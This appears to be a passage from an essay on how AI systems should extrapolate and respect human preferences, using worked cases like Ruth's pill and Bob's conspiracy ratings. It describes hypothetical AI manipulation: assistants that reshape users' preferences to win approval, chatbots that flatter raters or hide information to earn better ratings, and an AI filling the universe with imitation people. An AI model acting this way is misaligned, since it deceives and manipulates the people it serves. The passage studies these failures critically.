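Another difficulty is that when a robot consults more than one person, they may mislead it to get more of what they want, as Fickinger and colleagues note. If the hospital's AI added up how strongly each relative said they felt about the death certificate, Hanna and Idris would both have a reason to exaggerate. The AI could arrange things so that exaggerating meant giving up something else they wanted, and Fickinger and colleagues study how far such sacrifices discourage people from misleading the robot. But then the answers might depend on how much each person was able to give up.

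### Approval that the AI has helped to create

Suppose Ruth takes the pill and loves it, but her assistant has spent the month introducing her to other people who don't sleep, filling her nights with things she enjoys and explaining away each difficulty. She may love the pill because it suits her, or because the assistant has turned her into someone who approves of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI can change. In their example, Bob doesn't want his AI to show him conspiracy theories, and rates being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives as he is shown each theory, showing him three in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting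 him scores higher than leaving him alone.

No plan is best by both sets of Bob's preferences, so somebody has to decide which should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a problem with each:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| His final preferences | His earlier objections count for nothing |
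| His initial preferences | The AI may stop him from changing his mind |
| The preferences he would have had without the AI | The AI gives up on helping him improve on them |
| His preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | There may be almost nothing the AI can do |
| His preferences about the next step only | The AI may show him clickbait that he soon regrets |
| One privileged set of preferences, as in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) | Somebody has to choose the set |
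| All the preferences he could come to have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

They compare the usual way of training chatbots to the standard of final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Following a person's initial preferences, which may look safer, can also lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants to become a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows this wish encourages him to become a poet, and keeps encouraging him after he has become one and hates it. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one.

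We can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is objectionable. The same −100 and +100 could describe a boy who dreads his first swimming lesson and later loves to swim, and most people would be glad that somebody had taken him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a cautious AI that favours inaction or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They add that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to do so. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would.

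Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the second course. They think AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D measures how dissatisfied she then is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction designers will tolerate. By itself, this test has the same weakness as judging by Bob's final preferences, because an assistant could pass it by lowering Ruth's standards instead of giving her a better life.

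Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions. The AI must not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend, and it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. It must also limit how far her preferences move from what they would have been under some comparison policy. These conditions would stop an assistant from winning Ruth's approval by lying to her or by transforming her character in a month. They might not stop one that chose accurate facts to suit her mood.

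A lot depends on what the AI's influence is compared with. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be leaving the person alone in some cases, and could be teaching by a human tutor for a student. They admit that comparing with no intervention is inadequate if someone's present preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Their measure of total influence also adds up the gap from the comparison at every step, so it penalises lasting improvements. If an assistant helps Ruth to value patience 10 points more and the change lasts, this uses up 10 points of the allowance in the first month and 120 within a year. Nobody has yet tested these proposals on people, and the paper leaves open how to measure most of the quantities.

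The test for brainwashing applies here too. Ruth's approval means little if her assistant could have got her to approve of the opposite just as easily, much as ChatGPT's moral advice moved readers in either direction. A commenter on an online post about extrapolation suggested a similar check, in which one AI argues for a plan to one judge while a similar AI argues against it to another. If the judges reach very different conclusions, persuasion has probably affected them more than the merits of the plan. The commenter worried that the first AI might bribe the second, and judges who agree may just share a prejudice.

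Ruth could also list beforehand which changes in herself she would welcome. She might be happy to become more patient but not to care less about her sister. Her assistant could then compare her later approval with the list. She should be able to revise it, because otherwise the assistant will hold her to preferences she has outgrown for good reasons.

### Whether extrapolation can wait

Carlsmith thinks people can postpone most of the difficult questions about extending human values. An AI can recognise without subtle philosophy that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. People often make ethical mistakes, and most do no permanent damage. An AI that is unsure about a case can often ask. Carlsmith would first build AIs that reliably avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use them to help work out how an AI should handle harder questions, such as how to govern the settlement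 of space.

Carlsmith doesn't think the question of what counts as manipulation can wait, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. Asking people about it can also fail, because the wording may determine the answer, there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated to explain. He imagines an AI deciding whether it would be manipulative to let someone interact with a million bots through some elaborate data structure. He also worries about policy decisions that people can't understand and that might become permanent.

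Armstrong argues in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* that an AI needs to know much of what people value before it can ask well. A robot that asks "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually wasting everyone's time, but the question is vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. The robot has to know what people care about to recognize when it should ask. It also needs to phrase the question fairly and interpret the answer. Armstrong thinks all of this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's extrapolated preferences.

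Armstrong was responding partly to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had proposed an AI that explains the options and asks people what they prefer. If their answer depends on the phrasing, the AI asks how they would like the question phrased. Armstrong objects that an AI whose only goal was to follow this procedure might fill the universe with imitation people who answered its questions. The AI would also have to aim for the procedure to achieve its purpose, and he thinks this requires more understanding of human values than people usually assume.

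A commenter replied that Alice can help Bob perfectly well without knowing what he would want after ideal reflection. She could even help an alien, though she would make mistakes, probably none of them catastrophic. Armstrong doubted this, arguing that Alice would read human motives into everything the alien did. The commenter answered that Alice should start by learning how the alien thinks, and be very cautious until she has.

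Armstrong seems right that asking never completely replaces understanding, but the cat example requires little extrapolation, since any assistant that knows ordinary facts about people can tell that they don't want their pets crushed. His argument is stronger when the outcome is new. If the treatment would also end Ruth's dreams, her assistant has to suspect that she might care about dreaming before it thinks of mentioning it. If the assistant leaves this out, her answer could be worthless even if she is an excellent judge of everything she was told.

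The two positions are also closer than they look. They differ mainly on how much an AI must know before its questions become safe, which nobody has measured. Armstrong accepts that an AI doesn't need to know all human values in advance, only enough to work out the rest when it needs them. He suggests that it could use other methods to learn enough to ask sensible questions, then use the answers to improve its understanding. Carlsmith wants an AI to understand manipulation before people rely on it.

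### When waiting does harm

Leaving Ruth alone scored 0 because her life would have gone on as before, but an unconscious patient may die while an AI waits for her to wake up and give an opinion. Suppose a treatment has the same chances as Ruth's, 70% of +10 and 30% of −50, but the patient dies without it, which we score at −100. Treating her has an expected value of −8, compared with −100 for waiting, so the AI has to extrapolate from whatever it knows about her, as a relative would.

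Keeping options open can also require action, so an AI would sometimes be wrong to treat doing nothing as the cautious choice. Doctors can't reverse a patient's death, but they can put her on a ventilator tonight and withdraw it next week if her family finds a letter refusing it.

Sometimes acting and waiting both permanently close off possibilities. If governments wait ten years to learn more about solar radiation management, they avoid side effects that nobody has thought of, but species may die out in the meantime because of warming it could have prevented. Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't automatically favour delay in such cases.

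Waiting has option value only if people will learn something that could change the decision. So before an AI postpones a choice, it should be able to say what it expects people to learn and by when. The hospital's AI might have a good reason to wait a month if engineers were checking whether the copy of Hanna and Idris's father had lost any memories. If nobody expects to learn anything, the delay only stops Idris from holding a funeral and leaves the copy asking when he can go home.
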